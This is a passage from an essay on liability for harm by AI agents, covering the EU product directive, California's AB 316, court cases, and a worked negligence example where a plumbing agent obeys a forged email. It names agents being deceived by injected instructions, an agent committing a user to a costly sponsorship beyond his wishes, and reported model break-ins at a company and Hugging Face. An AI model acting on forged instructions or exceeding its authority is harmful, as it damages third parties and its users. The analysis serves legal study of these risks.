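The BDI, Germany's main industry federation, objected to extending strict liability to software but welcomed the government's decision not to add stricter national rules (*Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen*, 2026). Januschewsky, who builds software with an AI coding agent and is about to release an app to test users, argues that the new liability matters more to small firms than the AI Act does.

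The European consumer organisation BEUC counts the revised rules among its successes and says they reflect today's market (*Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*). According to Inside Privacy, a study for the European Parliament concluded that neither the product directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI, and called for a separate strict liability regime (*European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*).

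Members of the European Parliament argued over AI liability on October 22, 2026. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes, saying "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages." The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on national governments' reluctance and said that the AI Act and the product directive cover some aspects of liability (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026).

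Van Sparrentak's charger example is a good argument for the existing directive, which makes the manufacturer pay for the fire, but it doesn't show that the manufacturer should also pay for a stolen €5,000. Kokalari's reply has a different weakness. Fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, as Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, pointed out in an interview that Soares cites.

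Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI, where the product directive leaves a clear gap. A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. That would protect the developer of an unreleased model like the one that broke into a company during Anthropic's tests. That company couldn't have claimed under the directive anyway, because only individuals can.

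## California's AB 316: no defence that the AI acted on its own

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, does much less than the EU's product directive, which gives injured people a new claim. Under AB 316, a company sued over harm done by AI can't argue in its defence that the AI acted on its own. The claimant still has to prove everything else, which will usually include negligence when an agent was deceived.

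### Blaming the chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not. Moffatt spent 1,630.36 Canadian dollars on two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused a refund.

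In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and took it to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The phrase "separate legal entity" is often quoted as the airline's own, but it is Rivers's paraphrase. Air Canada never explained its reasoning, so nobody has yet tested a well-prepared version of the argument.

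Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

In Munich, Google instead relied on the protection German law gives search engines, which are normally liable for what other people's pages say only after someone reports a clear violation. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, had contained false claims about two German publishing companies, including an accusation of subscription scams. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, 2026, the court denied Google this protection because the summaries were its own content. PPC Land reports three reasons: the summaries use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise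 have no remedy.

The Munich court also rejected Google's argument that users can check the facts themselves. Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the court thought a summary that reads like a complete answer, with no visible warning, gives people little reason to check. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have accepted similar liability under other German laws. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling, according to Security Management.

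The two decisions protect Moffatt, who had relied on a false statement, and the publishers, who were the subject of one. A company whose agent acts on a chatbot's wrong answer is in Moffatt's position, but may find it harder to show that its reliance was reasonable. Rivers was considering a bereaved customer, not a business that had arranged for software to act on the answer without anyone reading it.

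### What AB 316 removes and what it keeps

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" is broad enough to cover deployers, and apparently also a private customer who gives an agent a task.

The statute defines AI as a system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. A language-model agent easily fits this definition, but Knight Capital's router probably doesn't, because it followed fixed rules.

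Suppose the owner of an office building in Sacramento uses an agent to run the plumbing. Someone forges an email from the building's plumbing contractor, asking the agent to open a valve and flush the pipes. One pipe is open for repair, and the water ruins $3 million of electronics in the warehouse next door. Nobody ever finds the forger. The warehouse company sues the building's owner, who could try several arguments:

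| The owner's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to open the valve by itself | Barred |
| A leak in the warehouse roof had already ruined the goods | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have foreseen a forged email like this | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The agent's developer should have made it check the sender | Allowed, as evidence of someone else's fault |
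| The warehouse ignored a flood alarm for two hours | Allowed, as evidence of the claimant's own fault |

The statute lists allowed arguments because of industry lobbying. An earlier version of the bill contained only the ban. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that courts would use the ban to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators then added the allowed arguments, and the Children's Advocacy Institute (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, told the governor that this had ended the opposition.

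The ban on the autonomy defence may change the outcome of few cases. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called the defence theoretical and unlikely to succeed. The ban's main value is probably that it spares claimants years of litigation over it.

Under AB 316, a defendant can't argue that the AI acted by itself, but may argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did. The line between these arguments is unclear, and a good lawyer can turn the first into the second. The California Legislature's final analysis, *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), describes the bill as meant to rule out the claim that an AI "acted unforeseeably", but the amended text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability.

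Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the common claim that AI's unpredictability defeats causation. This objection seems right for a deceived agent, since only the type of harm has to be foreseeable and forged emails are common. The rephrased defence would work better if the agent had opened the valve for no reason anyone could reconstruct.

### Negligence and the forged email

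The warehouse company has to prove four things.

Under California law, people have a duty to use ordinary care in managing their property and are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to do so. A building owner clearly owes that duty to the owner of the warehouse next door. A courier firm that lost business while the warehouse dried out would have more trouble showing that it was owed a duty, because its loss is purely financial.

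*Breach* means that the owner was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, regardless of whether the agent acted reasonably. The warehouse company would point to the owner's decision to let an email open a valve without anyone confirming it.

Causation requires that better care would have made a difference. If someone had phoned the real contractor, the contractor would have denied sending the email and the valve would have stayed shut. But if the forger had also taken over the contractor's phone line, the call would have changed nothing. California courts ask whether the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm, so it needn't be the only cause.

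*Damage.* The ruined electronics are worth $3 million.

Breach is likely to be the main dispute, since duty and damage are plain and the contractor can testify about the phone call.

### Was the phone call worth making?

American lawyers often analyse breach with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A defendant is careless if:

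cost of the precaution < probability of the loss × size of the loss

Suppose that phoning the contractor before every valve change costs $20,000 a year in staff time. Without the calls, the chance of a $3 million flood is 2% a year:

2% × $3 million = $60,000

Because $20,000 is less than $60,000, skipping the calls looks careless. This comparison assumes that the calls would prevent every flood, but a court should count only the losses a precaution would avoid. The table does this with invented figures, except that the second row uses the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands.

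| Precaution | Yearly cost | Floods prevented | Expected loss avoided | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the contractor at a known number | $20,000 | 90% | $54,000 | Yes |
| Approval by staff who barely read the requests | $20,000 | 13.6% | $8,160 | No |
| Timer that shuts any valve after one minute | $2,000 | 80% | $48,000 | Yes |
| The call, if the timer is already there | $20,000 | 90% of the rest | $10,800 | No |

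An owner with the timer can reasonably skip the calls. The timer costs $2,000 a year and leaves $12,000 of expected damage, for a total of $14,000, compared with $26,000 for the calls alone. An owner who has neither can't avoid liability by arguing that the calls were expensive.

The 2% is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody has good statistics on forged emails to plumbing agents. If the true figure were 0.5%, the expected loss would be $15,000 and the calls wouldn't be worth making. The owner would argue for the low number, while jurors who have just seen photographs of the flood may imagine a high one. Juries also don't normally do this arithmetic. The judge tells them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, so the formula is more useful to a company choosing precautions in advance than to a jury.

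The loss in the formula includes harm to other people. If a flood would cost the owner only $100,000 in repairs, the owner's expected loss is $2,000 a year, and a budget based on that figure would not include the calls.

### When the forger's crime ends the owner's liability

AB 316 doesn't stop a defendant from arguing that the forger's crime was a superseding cause, because the forger is a person, not the AI. But under the Restatement of Torts, a crime doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The owner should have phoned the contractor because the email might be forged, so the forgery wouldn't relieve the owner of liability.

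Small changes to the story change the answer:

- The owner phones, but the forger has bribed the contractor's receptionist, who confirms the request. The owner took reasonable care and isn't liable, even though the agent obeyed a criminal.
- The forger gives up on email, breaks into the basement and turns the valve by hand. The agent's weakness played no part in the flood. The owner might still be liable for a broken lock, but not for the missing phone call.
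- The agent accepts requests only through the contractor's secure portal, and the forger gets in through a flaw that nobody knew about. The owner has a much better argument that this attack was unforeseeable.

Earlier warnings matter a great deal. If the agent had received two suspicious valve requests in the spring and the owner had done nothing, the owner's claim of surprise in June would be hard to believe. A building manager may never have read the published tests of prompt injection, but a court could still ask why the manager gave software control of the water without finding out how easily the software could be fooled.

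### Dividing the $3 million

Suppose a jury puts 60% of the blame on the forger, 25% on the owner and 15% on the developer of the agent. In California, each negligent defendant is generally liable for all of the claimant's economic loss, so the warehouse company can collect the full $3 million from either the owner or the developer. The two can then divide the forger's uncollectable share in proportion to their own. The owner would pay 25/40 of the total, or $1.875 million, and the developer would pay $1.125 million.

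The legislature's final analysis is misleading on this point. In its example, a navigation system reacts to an unmarked road closure by accelerating, and the car hits a pedestrian. The analysis says the pedestrian's compensation would be reduced in proportion to other parties' fault. Under a 1986 California ballot measure, that is true of compensation for pain and suffering but not for medical bills or lost wages.

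The percentages of fault that a jury assigns are the hardest part to predict. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes basing them on the log of what the user and the agent did. In one of its cases, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He said he couldn't pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

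Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In *pure tool use*, a person controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the goal or gives advice and the other carries it out, as in Davos. In *autonomous drift*, the agent replaces the user's goal with one of its own. A court would classify the harmful step by asking four questions of the log, which for the flood have fairly clear answers:

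1. Did a person set an overall goal? Yes, to run the plumbing.
2. Does an ordinary chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act? Yes, because flushing pipes is part of maintaining them.
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions? Yes.
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects outsiders, without confirmation? Yes.

The flood case therefore counts as collaborative planning. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Liability shifts to whoever gave the agent dangerous powers without a confirmation step. That points to the developer if it offered no such step, though the owner's share rises if the owner knowingly switched it off.

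The framework is useful for identifying when someone should have asked for confirmation, but less useful for detecting that the email was fake. All four answers would be the same if the email had been genuine, so a court also needs to know what the software could have discovered about the sender.

Yao's approach to autonomous drift conflicts with AB 316. Yao compares a drifting agent to an employee who abandons work for a private errand, and would free the user of all liability while holding the developer strictly liable. But AB 316 also applies to people who only used the AI. A user who told a court that the agent had drifted from its task would come close to arguing that the AI acted on its own, which the statute bars as a defence. The user would do better to present the same facts as evidence that the developer built the agent badly.

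Other proposals divide the loss differently. *Operational Agency* maps the people, companies and AI systems in a causal graph and treats an agent's safety design as evidence of how careful the humans were. A model product-liability bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would let victims bring claims against developers, distributors and deployers together, and would divide liability according to each party's contribution. It would also void contracts that shift a leading developer's liability to other businesses. In the flood, that could stop a model developer from passing its whole share to the small company that built the plumbing agent.

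### Chains of agents and missing logs

Suppose instead that the owner used several agents. The main agent, from company X, sends the forged email to a summarising agent from company Y, then passes the summary to a valve-control agent from company Z. The mail system had marked the sender as unverified, but Y's summary left that out. X's agent received what looked like a normal request from a known contractor, and Z's agent received what looked like a normal command from X's agent.

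AB 316 prevents X from blaming its own agent's autonomy, but X can still blame Y and Z. Each company can say that its agent responded properly to what it received, unless a record of each handoff lets a court see where the warning disappeared.

Srinivasan argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that current liability rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. In a chain of agents, the main agent may choose the others while it is working, so no person selected that combination and the deployer may not know who was involved. Product law has rules for defective components, but they assume that a manufacturer picked the parts in advance.

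Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity that links it to its developer. Legislators could then hold all the developers jointly liable, divide the loss by fault, or presume that the main agent's developer is responsible unless it proves otherwise. The presumption would work well in the flood case, because the warehouse company would have one obvious defendant and X, which connected the agents, is in the best position to demand records from Y and Z.

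Moffatt's case shows what a court can do when records are missing. Air Canada denied Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare but gave none of its own. Rivers drew an *adverse inference*, assuming that the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight.

Like the EU directive's presumption, that inference helps less against a company that never kept a log. To close this gap, Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of a defective design and apply the rule to whichever developer or deployer controlled the logging. Companies would then no longer benefit from keeping fewer records, which was a worry after Quoine. The rule would also create a privacy problem, since a complete log of an email-reading agent contains many other people's emails.

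### The case for strict liability

Under negligence law, a victim can't recover damages if everyone was careful, even with perfect logs. With the timer installed, the expected damage to the warehouse is still $12,000 a year, and the warehouse bears it. Strict liability would move that cost to the owner or the developer.

Strict liability would also affect whether people use an agent. Suppose the agent saves the owner $10,000 a year compared with a human caretaker, and the timer costs $2,000. The owner gains $8,000 a year while the neighbour loses $12,000 on average. Under negligence law the owner keeps the agent, although the two together would be $4,000 better off without it. Under strict liability the owner would have to pay for the neighbour's losses and would go back to the caretaker.

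However, strict liability for agents alone could push owners towards using a caretaker even when that is more dangerous, if the caretaker can also be fooled by a forged email and the owner pays for the caretaker's mistakes only when somebody was careless.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has made the best-known case for strict liability for advanced AI, mainly with catastrophes in mind. Weil argues that courts or legislators should treat developing and deploying the most dangerous systems as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives, for which American law already imposes strict liability. But no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter companies from risking one. Weil therefore proposes allowing punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have been catastrophic.

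Suppose a type of failure usually causes $1 million of damage, but for every thousand such accidents there is one catastrophe costing $100 billion. Each small accident carries an average of $100 million in catastrophic risk, and ordinary damages of $1 million would cover almost none of that risk. Courts would have to change their rules to follow Weil, since punitive damages normally require malice or something close to it. They would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, which is much harder than estimating the 2% in the flood.

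The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in a separate model bill that victims can't prove carelessness or a defect when a few companies hold the evidence about training and safety decisions. American claimants can demand internal documents once a lawsuit is under way, which partly solves this, but most victims can't afford the experts needed to read them. The bill covers only catastrophic harm from the most powerful systems, so the warehouse company would still have to prove negligence.

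### The draft CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on October 7, 2026, targets harm by agents, so it is closer to the everyday cases. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published that same day a separate plan for catastrophic risks.

The draft is meant to make developers easier to sue, but it could do so in ways that would affect the warehouse company very differently. A federal right to sue would give the company another court to sue in, but it might still have to prove that the developer was careless. Reversing the burden of proof would require the developer to show that it took reasonable care, perhaps with its test results for forged emails. Under strict liability, those test results would be largely irrelevant, and the dispute would shift to whether the agent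 caused the flood.

Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm sues AI companies, doubts that new rules are essential. He told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can do much of what new rules would do.

### Innovation, open models and the best person to prevent harm

The trade group Chamber of Progress warned that AB 316 would lead to a flood of lawsuits against AI companies and discourage investment. TechNet said it risked creating strict liability. The Assembly committee replied that the bill didn't change the basis for liability. That answers TechNet, but the investment argument deserves more attention when a proposal does impose strict liability, because insurers may charge premiums that only large firms can afford.

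One compromise is to offer companies protection from liability in exchange for safeguards. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls immunity a "carrot" for companies that accept measures such as outside audits. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have presumed that a developer wasn't liable if a private body had certified its model. But a certificate can become outdated. An audit in January is little evidence of how a model will handle an attack invented in June, and a company with immunity has less reason to look for that attack.

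Federal policy could become more favourable to the industry. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework that advises Congress to avoid open-ended liability and not to hold developers liable when third parties misuse their tools. It would leave oversight to existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission. If Congress adopted this, the plumbing agent's developer would call the forged email third-party misuse, and might escape liability even though it could easily have made the agent check senders. The framework also calls for one national standard that overrides state AI laws, except those that protect consumers, children and public safety. AB 316 might qualify for an exception, but a defendant would contest that.

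Supporters of strict liability also disagree about who should pay. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 forum post written after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, argues for putting full responsibility on the single party best able to prevent the harm, which it takes to be whoever runs the model. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even on Google's hardware, while Google would be liable for Moonshot's downloadable Kimi if Google ran it. The post would extend this rule to criminal liability. Several readers rejected that extension, and one compared it to prosecuting a dog's owner for biting someone when the dog did it.

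It's hard to name a single party best placed to prevent the flood. The owner could install the timer for $2,000. The agent's developer could make every customer's agent check senders for perhaps $500,000, or $50 for each of 10,000 buildings. The company running the model can make it more likely to question its inputs, but the company doesn't know that there are valves, let alone an open pipe. Putting all the liability on that company would leave the owner with no reason to buy the timer, unless a contract or an insurer required one.

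Open models make it harder to assign liability. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or force anyone to install a fix. Holding the developer liable for all the harm that follows could end free releases. But if only the operator is liable, a victim may have to sue an individual with no money or a shell company set up to hold no assets. The Future of Life Institute's product-liability bill would keep the developer responsible unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Removing a model's safeguards is a substantial change, but people do it so often that a developer would struggle to call it unforeseeable.

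One reader of the forum post suggested compulsory insurance, as with cars. This would deal with the shell companies and could also make owners buy the timer. An insurer that expected to pay $60,000 a year for floods without the timer and $12,000 with it could offer a discount of up to $48,000 for a $2,000 device. But the insurer would need to know how often forged emails open valves, and the lack of that figure is also what made the negligence case hard to decide.

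Another reader of the post gave a further argument for strict liability. Under negligence law, a developer that tests its agent, finds a weakness and releases the agent anyway has created evidence against itself. It could have avoided creating that evidence by not testing. Courts can reduce this problem by treating the failure to test as careless, as the legislature's analysis did with the navigation company that skipped its trials at road closures. But a court can do that only if it knows which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and standards for testing agents are still new.
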